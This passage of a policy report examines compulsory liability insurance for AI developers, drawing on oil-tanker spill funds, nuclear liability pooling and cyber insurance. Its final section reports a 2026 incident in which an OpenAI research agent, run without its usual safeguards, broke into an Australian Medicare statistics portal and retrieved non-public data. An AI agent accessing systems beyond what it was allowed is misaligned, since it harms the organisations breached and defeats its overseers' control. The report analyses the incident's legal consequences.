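On 7 December 2007 a crane barge operated by Samsung Heavy Industries struck the *Hebei Spirit*, a tanker anchored off South Korea, and about 10,900 tonnes of crude oil escaped. The tanker flew the Chinese flag and belonged to a Hong Kong company. Two mutual insurers covered it, one Chinese and the other Norwegian (Skuld).

Skuld signed an agreement with the Korean government in July 2008 and began paying claimants long before any court ruled, according to the IOPC Funds' *Hebei Spirit* (2019). The Korean court received 127,483 claims for KRW 4,227 billion. In 2013 it rejected about half and valued the rest at KRW 738 billion, a decision that drew some 150,000 objections. The final total was KRW 432.9 billion (£291 million) for 59,597 claims.

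The ship was large enough for the Convention's maximum liability limit of 89.77 million SDR to apply. Skuld converted this into won at the exchange rate of November 2008, during the financial crisis, and paid KRW 186.8 billion. Ten years later the court used a different rate and set the limit at KRW 139.4 billion. The 1992 Fund, which pays victims of tanker spills when the owner's share is not enough, had refunded the difference by July 2020, according to the IOPC Funds' *Hebei Spirit* (2020). The table shows who bore the loss after that refund, excluding interest.

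| Who paid | KRW billion | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shipowner's insurers | 139.4 | 32% |
| 1992 Fund | 182.2 | 42% |
| South Korean government (the remainder) | 111.3 | 26% |

Nobody in Korea had to sue a shipowner in Hong Kong. The legal proceedings took almost twelve years, but a special Korean law let the government pay claimants in full and then collect what it could from Skuld and the Fund. Most of the Fund's money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea. An AI equivalent would be a levy on large deployers.

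Samsung Heavy Industries, a domestic company, used a separate rule to cap its liability at KRW 5.6 billion, about 1.3% of the loss. The foreign owner's insurers paid 25 times as much, even though Samsung's barge had hit the owner's ship while it was at anchor. The Fund tried to recover money from Samsung in a Chinese court, which sent it back to Korea. The Fund then registered a claim for KRW 134.8 billion against the KRW 5.6 billion.

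The Fund also covers ships too small to need insurance under the Convention. The tanker *Nesa R3* sank off Muscat in 2013 carrying 840 tonnes of bitumen, well below the 2,000-ton threshold. The Fund settled 28 of 33 claims for about 3.5 million Omani rials (roughly $9 million), according to the IOPC Funds' *Nesa R3* (2025). By 2025 the funds had dealt with nearly 160 spills and paid about $1 billion in all.

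### Iran loses its insurers in 2012

Whoever controls the insurance a ship needs to trade can stop it from trading. Most tankers get their liability cover from protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, which are mutual insurers owned by shipowners. In 2012 most of the large clubs, and much of the reinsurance behind the others, were in Europe. The European Union banned European companies from insuring Iranian oil shipments, with full effect from 1 July. The ban therefore affected a Korean tanker taking Iranian oil to Korea, although no European was buying the oil.

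The US government estimated that Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.5 million in 2012. The insurance ban can't explain the whole drop, because Europe stopped buying Iranian oil on the same day and the US was tightening its banking sanctions. South Korea is better evidence of the ban's effect. The US had exempted it from those sanctions in June, but it still stopped importing Iranian oil in July because it couldn't insure the tankers.

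The effect weakened as buyers found substitutes for the insurance. Japan's parliament agreed to guarantee up to $7.6 billion per tanker from public money. South Korea resumed imports in the autumn, using Iranian tankers with Iranian insurance. An insurance requirement keeps out a product only if the importing country insists on good insurance, and countries that badly wanted the oil accepted those substitutes.

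### Tankers with doubtful insurance

Russia's invasion of Ukraine produced a much larger fleet outside the main clubs. Since December 2022, Western insurers have been allowed to cover Russian crude shipped to other countries only if it sells below a price cap. Sellers who wanted a higher price bought old tankers and insured them elsewhere, or not at all. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) gives an estimate of about 1,000 tankers in this "shadow fleet", or 15–20% of the world's total. Some of these ships have real policies from Russian companies, so the number of uninsured tankers is lower.

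Other tankers carried insurance documents with no real insurance behind them. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported in 2025 that Ro Marine, a company registered in Norway and run by Russians, had issued such documents to tankers in the shadow fleet. Ro Marine had no licence to sell insurance, and Norway's financial regulator had ordered it to stop. A port official checking one of its certificates would have seen the name of a Norwegian insurer, which normally suggests that the cover is sound.

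Forgers also imitate the authorities that are supposed to check. The Ukrainian news site Ekonomichna Pravda describes websites that mimic African ship registries and maritime administrations and produce documents for Russian and Iranian oil shippers. Under the Convention the flag state vouches for the insurance, so a ship with a fictitious flag state may have no real authority vouching for its insurance. *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the International Maritime Organization had identified 587 ships of all types flying false flags by December 2026. In November 2025 the director of the IOPC Funds urged governments to verify insurers and certificates, according to Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds*.

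#### The *Caroline Bezengi*

The *Caroline Bezengi*, a 25-year-old tanker under sanctions, was taking about 800,000 barrels of Russian oil to India when it got into difficulty off Yemen on 8 June 2026 after an apparent blast. It ran aground on an Omani marine reserve on 30 June. By 12 August the spilled oil covered more than 2,000 square kilometres and was reaching the mainland, according to MarineLink's *Oil Spill From Sanctioned Tanker Reaches Oman Coastline* (2026).

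FleetLeaks puts the clean-up cost at $200–500 million. The registered owner had already dissolved, and the flag state had suspended its registry over fraud. On 11 August, Sellers (2026), in *A sanctioned tanker is rotting off Oman's coast*, wrote that Oman was largely paying for the response itself. Three days later, Sellers (2026), in *A sanctioned Russian insurer has quietly emerged behind the salvage*, relayed a report in the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List that AlfaStrakhovanie, a large Russian insurer, was understood to be funding the work. The European Union and Britain have both sanctioned AlfaStrakhovanie for insuring Russian oil shipments, so the salvage crews needed waivers to accept its money. In September, FleetLeaks wrote that no insurer had yet come forward to pay for the clean-up.

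The IOPC Funds refused to pay for the clean-up because they treated the incident as an act of war, although nobody had claimed an attack. A shipowner has the same defence under the Convention, and its insurer can use it too. Oman might therefore have had trouble collecting even from the owner or insurer of a well-insured tanker. Without that defence, the insurer of a tanker this size would have owed perhaps $70 million, and the Fund could have brought the total to about $280 million.

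Oman could not have checked the ship's certificate in port either, because the ship was only passing by. India, its destination, has approved several Russian insurers. Port checks give much more protection to the countries where a tanker stops than to those it passes along the way.

European governments have started boarding tankers at sea and have targeted ships that falsely claimed to be registered in Cameroon, according to Irish and Saul's *Europe Targets Shadow Fleet Tankers Falsely Flying Cameroon Flag, Sources Say* (2026). A ship with a false flag has no country to protect it from a search. Russia has responded by moving tankers to its own flag, and a large group of tankers carrying Russian oil went through the English Channel on 19–20 September, according to the Robert Lansing Institute's *Russian Flag as a Shield* (2026).

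Governments have used tanker insurance for two conflicting purposes. Oman needed the ship to have a solvent insurer it could sue, but sanctions were meant to deprive ships like this one of such insurers. A government that requires AI developers to carry insurance, and then bars its insurers from covering Chinese developers, would have the same problem if people kept using the Chinese models.

### What AI has in place of a port

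The tanker scheme depends on a physical entry point where officials can stop the ship, a certificate they can check, a solvent insurer that victims can sue locally, and a liability cap that makes the risk insurable. It also depends on governments being willing to turn away cheap oil.

| | Tanker | Model sold as an online service | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Yes | Partly | Only at the first download, or where a company hosts the model |
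| Certificate that can be checked | Yes, though forgers exploit weak registries | Possible | Possible for the original file |
| Solvent insurer within reach | Usually | Possible, if the law demands one | Unlikely, unless a host or deployer buys the cover |
| Capped liability | Yes, by tonnage | Possible | Possible, but hard to scale to the risk |

An online service depends on companies that a court can reach, and a government could use them as it uses ports. It could forbid Apple to list MiniMax's apps, or Stripe to process its subscriptions, until MiniMax showed proof of insurance. It could also order internet providers to block the website. Determined users would get around the block, and a free service has no payments to stop, but a developer that wants paying customers would lose most of them. Because the developer runs the model itself, officials could look up its insurance certificate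 in a public register at any time, as the Coast Guard can for a ship.

In the invented example from the first section, such a law might require the online seller to carry $50 million of cover with a local insurer. The victim of a $100 million accident would then be certain to have a defendant in court (J = 1), would still have an even chance of winning, and could collect at least half the damages. The expected payment would rise from $3.5 million to $25 million. For a $1 billion accident, the cover would still pay only $50 million, so the expected payment from the insurer would also be $25 million. Compulsory insurance works well for ordinary injuries but covers little of a catastrophe, unless something like the 1992 Fund pays compensation beyond the insurance.

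For downloadable weights, the repository is the closest equivalent to a port. Hugging Face could refuse to host an uninsured model, and officials could tie the insurance certificate to the file's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents. But a changed copy has a different fingerprint, and while a tanker has to return to port with every cargo, copies already downloaded can circulate without going back through the repository.

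The developer also has less reason than a tanker owner to buy insurance. A tanker owner without insurance loses the income from every voyage to a country that checks for it. A developer that gives its model away loses no sales if an American repository deletes it, though it may lose attention and future customers. A law could instead require the business that hosts or deploys the model to carry the insurance.

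A legislature could cap liability for either kind of model, but it would need a measure to replace tonnage, which works for tankers because a bigger tanker can spill more oil. Training computation, the ARCH Act's measure, would again favour efficient laboratories. The number of users or the revenue would be a rough guide to the possible harm from an online service, but the developer of a downloadable model doesn't know how many people are running it or what they have changed.

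## Mandatory insurance for frontier AI developers

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes requiring companies that train the most advanced AI models to carry insurance against the harm their models do to other people. A similar rule applies to large oil tankers, which most of the world's ports turn away if they have no proof of insurance.

Weil, the law professor who also wants strict liability for powerful AI, is mainly concerned with who should check that a model is safe. Several American bills would give the job to licensed private auditors (independent verification organisations), which the developer would choose and pay. Weil thinks these auditors would be too lenient, as the credit rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis, whereas an insurer that is too lenient has to pay the claims.

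Under Weil's plan, the government would set the minimum coverage and ensure that insurers stay solvent. Insurers would assess the models and set premiums based on what they can observe, such as training computation, safety tests and how widely the developer deploys its models. They would charge more when evidence is limited. Each policy would cover the whole company for a year, with a new assessment if the developer starts a frontier training run or decides to release a model's weights.

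Private insurers can't cover the worst cases. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and thinks an AI catastrophe could cost as much. He would require insurance only for losses that private capital can pay. If one frontier developer caused a larger loss, all of them would owe a share. Beyond that, he suggests a public backstop like the federal terrorism insurance programme, which shares losses with the private sector up to $100 billion a year.

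Weil doesn't discuss foreign developers, and two parts of his argument are weaker when applied to them. He writes that the system is working if a company slows down because it can't afford the premium, but that is true only if its customers can't switch to an uninsured competitor abroad. He also relies on insurers losing money when they underestimate a risk. But a liability insurer owes nothing until its customer does, and Weil and Arnold had warned that insurance probably won't work without liability. If nobody can make a developer in Hangzhou pay, its insurer can charge almost nothing and still profit. To prevent this, the law would have to let victims sue the insurer directly.

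### How reactor owners share the cost of an accident

Weil takes the idea of shared liability from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Congress passed the act because insurers would not cover commercial reactors at a price utilities could afford, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 study by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

The owner of a large reactor must buy $500 million of liability insurance for the site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the large reactors in the country share the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor. Nobody has to pay more than about $24.7 million per reactor in one year. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers come to:

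$500 million + (95 × $158 million) ≈ $15.5 billion

The law caps the industry's total liability at about this amount. For anything above it, Congress has promised only to review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million, and the owners have never had to pay into the second layer.

Regulators can enforce these payments because a reactor can't run without a licence and can't leave the country. An owner that refused to pay its share would risk losing the use of a plant worth billions. Owners must also show that they could pay. Because an accident at one plant costs all of them money, they have a reason to watch each other. After Three Mile Island, they set up an institute that inspects every plant.

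Foreign reactors are not part of the pool. When fallout from Chernobyl contaminated crops and animals in Western Europe in 1986, the Soviet Union paid the affected farmers nothing. Britain and West Germany compensated their own farmers.

Suppose ten American AI developers each carry $300 million of insurance and agree to share larger losses equally, and one of them causes $10 billion of damage. Its insurer pays $300 million, and the ten developers split the rest, paying $970 million each. Now suppose a foreign developer outside the pool causes the damage instead. If the pool covers only its members' accidents, the victims get nothing from it. If it covers everyone's, each American developer pays $1 billion for a competitor's accident and the competitor pays nothing. The American developers also could not have prevented the accident, because they have no right to inspect the foreign developer's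 laboratories.

Requiring a foreign developer to join the pool would not be enough, because the pool bills its members after an accident. A reactor owner paying $24.7 million a year would need more than six years to pay its full share. A developer with no local assets could leave the country's market after the first instalment. The government would need to hold the developer's share in advance or charge the businesses that use AI models, much as the fund for tanker spills charges companies that receive oil.

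CSIS also questions the comparison because reactors are few, one agency supervises them, and an accident happens in one place, while a fault in a popular model could injure the customers of thousands of businesses at once. A pool for AI would therefore need its own rules about what counts as a single accident and who owes how much. CSIS still prefers Price-Anderson's layers to a terrorism-style backstop, because the industry would pay before taxpayers did. It cites an industry report that suggested about $500 million of private insurance beneath an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars.

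### What insurers sell in 2026

A government has to know that insurers will sell coverage before it makes coverage compulsory. But insurers have been asking American state regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, and the regulators have approved more than 80% of the requests, CSIS reports. More than 60 insurers have filed such exclusions. One, from W.R. Berkley, bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose coverage just because a plaintiff alleges that AI was used.

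Insurers do not have to use an approved exclusion, and AIG has said it has no plans to use its own. Product liability and general liability policies can still cover physical injury and property damage caused by AI. If the Ohio retailer in the earlier example were liable for house fires after running a free Chinese model, its ordinary policy might pay. But if its insurer adopted a broad exclusion at the next renewal, the victims could collect only what the retailer owns. Exclusions would therefore weaken laws, such as the AI LEAD Act, that make local deployers pay in place of absent foreign developers.

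Specialist insurers sell some AI cover, but not much. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers can't afford for one mistake by an AI provider to become "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

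Abraham and Sharkey (2026) are more optimistic in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that many existing policies cover AI liability without mentioning it, and they expect specialist AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance became a $16.6 billion business in the United States, but the market took about twenty years to mature, according to CSIS. A mandate could speed up the growth of AI cover by guaranteeing insurers customers, but if Congress required $1 billion of cover next year, even OpenAI might be unable to buy it.

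China is trying to expand the supply of AI insurance. In March 2026 four government bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for priority technologies, including AI. The guidelines call for a national system of risk reserves and pilot schemes in three regions. PICC, a large state-controlled insurer, already covers companies whose AI-generated content infringes copyright, misuses someone's likeness or damages a reputation.

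A Chinese developer might therefore find insurance more easily than an American one, but that insurance would not necessarily help a foreign victim. The PICC insurance that CSIS describes does not cover physical injury. And a victim in Texas might find it no easier to collect from PICC in Shanghai than from a developer with no American assets. A government that accepts foreign insurance policies should require the insurer to keep enough money in the country to pay claims. Many foreign insurers that sell specialist insurance to Americans already hold trust funds in the United States.

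### Can insurers tell a safe developer from a dangerous one?

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that insurance will make AI safer, because it did little for computer security. In 2012 the US government hoped that cyber insurers would learn which precautions worked and give discounts to companies that took them. They write that this mostly did not happen because companies hid attacks and attackers changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise.

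Insurers also relied on questionnaires instead of inspecting customers' systems. A company could truthfully answer that it used encryption even if the encryption was badly set up. Most insurers ended up basing premiums on revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security saved little or nothing. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder for insurers, because experts do not agree on which safeguards work and a fault in one widely used model could produce claims from many customers at once.

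A month later, in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) accepted that insurers could probably price some AI risks well, such as self-driving car crashes, which are frequent and hard to hide. They also described how lawyers supplied by cyber insurers sometimes keep investigators from recording which safeguards failed, in case a plaintiff gets hold of the report. This protects the insurer from claims but leaves everyone else knowing less about how to prevent the next attack. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require companies to report incidents and test their models.

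Weil answers similar objections without naming the two authors. He argues that insurers don't need to know the exact probability of an accident, only a price at which they are willing to offer coverage, and that they insured satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses. He adds that yearly policies let insurers keep up with the technology. He also argues that many precautions against insurable accidents, such as stronger containment and closer monitoring of AI agents, help against catastrophes too large to insure.

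These replies show that insurers could sell the cover, but Schwarcz and Wolff mostly doubt that the premiums would reward safety. Weil expects an insurer that misjudges risk to lose money or customers. But cyber insurance is profitable overall even though many premiums ignore the customer's precautions, so an insurer can survive by pricing the average risk correctly.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies directly to Schwarcz and Wolff. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, but did the underlying research before joining. Trout writes that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and require some basic protections, and that testing an AI model for dangerous behaviour is cheaper than testing a reactor. Nuclear insurers also had very little data in the 1970s, but their estimate of one serious incident per 400 years of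 a reactor's operation was roughly right. A government report of the time had estimated one per 20,000 years.

Trout also argues that even crude premiums are useful. If they rise with a company's size or the scale of its deployments, a developer pays more as it exposes more people to risk. Trout concedes that insurance can weaken a company's incentive to be careful, but argues that it is more likely to help where that incentive was already too weak. A foreign developer that expects to escape lawsuits has too little incentive to be careful.

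The example from the start of this report shows how much depends on pricing. A safeguard costs $200,000 and reduces the chance of a $100 million accident by one percentage point. Suppose every developer must carry $50 million of insurance from a local insurer whom victims can sue directly. The table shows what the safeguard is worth to each developer.

| Developer | No insurance | Premium ignores the safeguard | Premium rewards the safeguard |
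|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | $500,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Foreign, selling online from abroad | $35,000 | $17,500 | $267,500 |

The domestic developer buys the safeguard in every case, because it still has to pay the second $50 million itself. The foreign developer buys it only if the premium falls by at least $182,500, which is most of the $250,000 the insurer expects to save. If Schwarcz and Wolff are right about pricing, the mandate still gets the foreign developer's victims paid, but it doesn't make that developer more careful.

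Insurers may find some foreign models easier to assess than American ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it for weeks without the developer's permission. By contrast, Anthropic released its Mythos model only to approved users, and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that such restrictions leave insurers unable to evaluate frontier models, according to CSIS. But even with an open-weight model, an insurer would need access to the laboratory to assess how well the developer guards its unreleased models or contains its agents.

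### Making a foreign developer buy cover

A legislature could use insurance to bind a foreign developer in several ways. To compare their costs, consider an example with invented numbers, in which the law requires $50 million of cover and a small foreign developer earns $5 million a year in the country. The developer has a 0.5% chance each year of a claim that uses up the whole $50 million, so its expected claims are $250,000 a year.

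#### Proof of cover before sale

The developer would have to show a regulator a certificate of insurance before selling anything. App stores and payment processors could also check the certificate, as port officials check those of tankers. An insurer might charge $400,000 a year, which is 8% of the small developer's revenue. That amount would be a small expense for MiniMax, which took in $116.6 million in half a year, though MiniMax would probably pay more because it has more users.

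California already requires manufacturers that test self-driving cars on public roads to have $5 million of insurance, a bond of that size, or proof that they can pay claims themselves. Chinese companies such as Baidu and WeRide have obtained testing permits. Unlike these cars, a chatbot can be used in California without being physically located there.

The certificate must also be backed by funds that can pay claims. Tanker owners have bought insurance documents from a company that was not allowed to sell insurance, and a developer could set up its own insurance subsidiary, or captive. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered this. If the captive holds only the developer's money and keeps it abroad, the victim is no better off. Trout objects even to domestic captives, because a company's own subsidiary is unlikely to challenge it over safety.

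This approach does little about open-weight models, because a developer that gives its model away makes no sale at which anyone could ask for an insurance certificate. The law could treat an upload to a local repository as a sale, but the developer could then upload the model to a repository abroad.

#### A bond or deposit

The developer could instead deposit money with a court or government agency, which would only have to check the balance. A victim who won a judgment would collect from the deposit. Nobody would need to calculate a premium, so most of Schwarcz and Wolff's objections would not apply, and the developer would have its own money at stake.

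But a deposit is far too expensive for a small developer. If the developer could earn 8% a year by investing the $50 million, the deposit would cost it $4 million a year, or 80% of its revenue. It could ask a surety company to guarantee the payment, but the surety would expect the developer to repay any money it paid out, and would probably want collateral from a startup. The government could reduce the deposit to one year's local revenue, $5 million. The smaller deposit would cost the developer about $400,000 a year, the same as the insurance, but would cover only a tenth of the claim.

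Alibaba could afford a $50 million deposit, though it would have little reason to pay one for a model it gives away.

#### A local insurer that victims can sue

Louisiana has long let victims sue insurers directly, as the tanker convention does. In *Watson v. Employers Liability Assurance Corp.* (1954), a Louisiana woman said that a home hair-waving product made in another state had injured her. The manufacturer's policy, issued in Massachusetts by a British insurer, barred suits against the insurer until a court had decided that the manufacturer was liable. The US Supreme Court let her sue the insurer anyway, because Louisiana had an interest in the care and compensation of people injured there. Louisiana narrowed its law in 2024 but still lets victims sue the insurer in some cases, including when the manufacturer is insolvent, can't be served or doesn't answer the lawsuit, which are the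 usual problems with a foreign developer.

Insurance regulators, who already check whether insurers can pay their claims, would do most of the checking. A small developer might pay $500,000 for insurance instead of $400,000, since the law would stop the insurer from rejecting a victim's claim because of something the developer did, such as hiding a failed safety test. The insurer could then try to recover the money from the developer. It would be better at this than most victims, since it could demand collateral in advance or refuse to renew the policy.

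Yearly policies fit open-weight models badly because a developer could insure a model for the year of its release and then stop paying while people continued to use their copies. One solution is to charge a single premium at release for several years of cover, perhaps five to match the period of liability in the ARCH Act. At $500,000 a year, that premium would be $2.5 million, half the small developer's annual revenue, for a model that may earn it nothing.

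#### A duty on the businesses that use the model

The law could forbid cloud companies and deployers to use uninsured models. Officials would check these local businesses and could fine those that broke the rule. If the developer didn't buy insurance, the cloud company could buy it and pass on the cost to its customers. A $400,000 premium divided among 500 customers is $800 each. A small firm that ran its own copy would have to pay the whole premium, so the rule would push small firms towards the large cloud companies.

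Small foreign developers would not have to pay anything themselves, but they could lose customers. A cloud company has to pay for a safety assessment before it can insure a model, and may decide not to for a model that few people use. Alibaba's Qwen models would probably remain available, while a new laboratory's first model might not.

Of these approaches, only this one covers copies of an open-weight model that a business has already downloaded. But it would not help people who use a chatbot on a foreign website, or people harmed by a criminal running a model at home. The ARCH Act's drafters would probably dislike it, since the Future of Life Institute states in the bill's findings that no deployer can absorb or insure against a catastrophe. The Act doesn't require developers to carry insurance either.

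| | Who checks | Effect on open weights | Yearly cost to the small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of cover | Regulator, app stores, payment processors | Little, unless an upload counts as a sale | $400,000 |
| Full deposit | Court or government agency | Little, because few would pay for a free release | $4 million |
| Local insurer open to direct suit | Insurance regulator | Needs several years of cover at release | $500,000 |
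| Duty on deployers and clouds | Regulator inspects local businesses | Covers business use, including existing copies | Nothing directly, but may lose customers |

A government could combine the last two. Developers that run their own services would need a local insurer, and businesses that run downloaded models would need to insure them. A foreign website with few paying customers in the country could still ignore the rule, and the government would have to decide whether blocking it was worth the effort.

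### The FRONTIER Act

No American bill from 2025 or 2026, including the AI LEAD Act, appears to require AI developers to carry liability insurance.

Weil sees a bipartisan bill from July 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as an opportunity to require insurance, since that would take only an amendment. The bill would require the biggest developers to have licensed private auditors assess how they manage catastrophic risks. It applies to developers operating "in interstate or foreign commerce", and it counts releasing a model for others to copy as deploying it. So a Chinese company that offers open weights to Americans could fall under the bill even if it sold nothing.

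However, the bill's size thresholds would let most foreign developers escape. A developer would need a licensed auditor only if it and its affiliates had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, and it had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. At its 2026 pace, MiniMax would take in about $700 million in three years. Alibaba's revenue is far above the threshold, but American officials might struggle to prove how much it had spent on AI or how much computation it had used. Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, even if developers learned to build dangerous models more cheaply.

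An insurance requirement that used the same definition would therefore apply to OpenAI and Google, possibly to Alibaba, but not to MiniMax. Congress could avoid this by basing the requirement on the number of American users or on what a model can do.

The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, and a new version would still need the president's signature. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks want to hold developers financially responsible through existing liability law rather than new rules. Existing law does not require a foreign developer to prove that it can pay before it enters the American market.

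## The Australian Medicare breach and harm done directly from abroad

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent in-house and had not sold or released it to anyone. Someone harmed by such a breach may have no local business to hold responsible, and there may have been no sale that required the developer to carry insurance. They would have to sue the developer, and might have to collect any damages in its home country.

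### From the breach to the apology

The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it got into the statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information, or deleted anything.

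OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, in an email to an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent it.

OpenAI wrote in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that "We are sorry and working to do better in the future", and promised stronger safeguards and help with Australia's cyber defences. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to appear before a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "completely unacceptable" but its direct implications "minor", according to Information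 Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). He had earlier said OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

### What Australia has proposed

On 10 November Albanese announced a new regulator and mandatory standards for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The government plans to legislate in 2027 and has not yet said how large the penalties will be.

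Because the standards cover development, OpenAI would have to meet them for models it trains in the United States as a condition of doing business in Australia. Under the announced wording, the standards would not apply to a laboratory with no Australian business, even if it caused the same breach.

It is unclear whether the June breach broke any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Under the federal Criminal Code, a person commits the basic offence of unauthorised access only if they intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. An AI agent is not a person, and OpenAI's staff seem to have discovered the breach only weeks later. The government's review therefore suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. Australia introduced a similar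 offence for foreign bribery in 2024. The government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, though this one only asks agencies to consider options. Even if a company were convicted, the victim would not necessarily receive any money.

### No deployer, importer or distributor

The AI LEAD Act would make some deployers liable in place of an absent foreign developer, and the EU's Product Liability Directive does the same to importers. Neither rule would have helped here, because no other business used or imported the agent. Australia's product liability law makes manufacturers strictly liable for unsafe goods, including software, but only for goods they supply in trade or commerce, and OpenAI hadn't supplied the agent to anyone.

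Compulsory insurance would help only if the policy covered training and internal use, as Weil's company-wide policies would. A developer with no Australian customers would never have to show Australia a policy.

The victim may still have a local defendant if the breached organisation was careless about security. Suppose a foreign developer's agent disables a hospital's computers. A patient is injured, and a clinic that paid the hospital to run its booking system loses business. The patient could generally collect the full loss from the hospital. The clinic might collect only part of its loss, because Australian statutes usually limit each wrongdoer's liability for financial loss caused by carelessness to its own share, even if another wrongdoer can't pay.

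In *Hunt & Hunt Lawyers v Mitchell Morgan Nominees* (2013), two fraudsters tricked a lender whose solicitors had drafted the mortgage carelessly. The solicitors had to pay only 12.5% of the loss, and the lender could recover the rest only from the fraudsters, who were bankrupt. The clinic would likewise have to collect the foreign developer's share abroad or go without it.

### Which torts fit

Australian law is less favourable than American law to the strict liability Weil wants for AI. In *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994), Australia's highest court, the High Court, absorbed the old strict liability rule for the escape of dangerous things into negligence. In *Bird v DP* (2024), it refused to make organisations automatically liable for the wrongs of people who work for them but are not employees. No Australian court appears to have applied these decisions to an AI agent, but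 they suggest that a claimant would have to prove OpenAI itself was at fault.

Negligence is the obvious claim for an injured patient, but it is harder to use for purely financial loss, such as the cost of investigating a breach. In those cases courts consider, among other things, whether the defendant controlled the risk and whether the claimant could have protected itself. OpenAI had considerable control over how it trained and tested its agent, and running it without the usual safeguards looks careless in hindsight. But OpenAI could answer that nobody had seen a breach like this before, and that Services Australia was responsible for securing its own website. The first answer would be much weaker for a breach today.

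Services Australia could also try suing for trespass to goods, the tort of directly interfering with someone else's property. The tort seems well suited to entering a computer without permission, but Australian courts have not settled whether it covers an intrusion that damages nothing.

Since June 2025, individuals have been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy without proving loss. They must show that the defendant acted intentionally or recklessly, not just carelessly. If OpenAI is right that the agent saw no personal information, nobody has grounds for such a claim over the Medicare breach.

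### Whether an Australian court would hear the case

Tran lists jurisdiction and choice of law among the problems raised by the Australian mayor's abandoned defamation claim against OpenAI. Jurisdiction is less of a problem in Australia than in the United States. Australian court rules generally let a claimant serve a foreign defendant if the claimant suffered at least part of the damage in Australia. The defendant need not have customers in the country or have aimed anything at it. The defendant can ask the court to halt the case, but must usually show that the court is a clearly inappropriate place to hear it.

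Two High Court decisions reached different conclusions about where a cross-border wrong takes place. In *Dow Jones v Gutnick* (2002), an American publisher had put an article about a Melbourne businessman on servers in New Jersey. The court let him sue in Victoria because readers had downloaded the article there. In *Voth v Manildra Flour Mills* (1990), a New South Wales company blamed its losses on an accountant in Missouri. The court decided that any carelessness had occurred in Missouri and halted the Australian case.

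OpenAI could compare itself to the accountant, because it trained and supervised the agent in the United States. The claimant would reply that the agent entered a computer in Australia. That argument is stronger for trespass, which happens where the property is, than for negligence. An Australian judge would probably keep a case about a break-in to an Australian government website, but no decision on an AI agent settles the point.

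### What OpenAI has in Australia

OpenAI announced a Sydney office in 2025. A foreign company that carries on business in Australia must register and appoint a local agent to receive lawsuits. A company that avoids this by using a subsidiary still has staff and money in the country. But a victim who wins against the American parent can't automatically collect from a subsidiary that did not train the AI agent. The victim could ask an Australian court to seize money that local customers owe the parent, or the parent's shares in the subsidiary.

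The prime minister's department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* recommends encouraging frontier developers to set up research, training and safety work in Australia "to maximise leverage". The breach has also brought more scrutiny of data centre approvals, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Australia can gain some influence over a developer by threatening to refuse an approval. But refusing it would keep out investment that might have given victims assets to claim against, at least if the developer owned the data centre instead of renting space in it.

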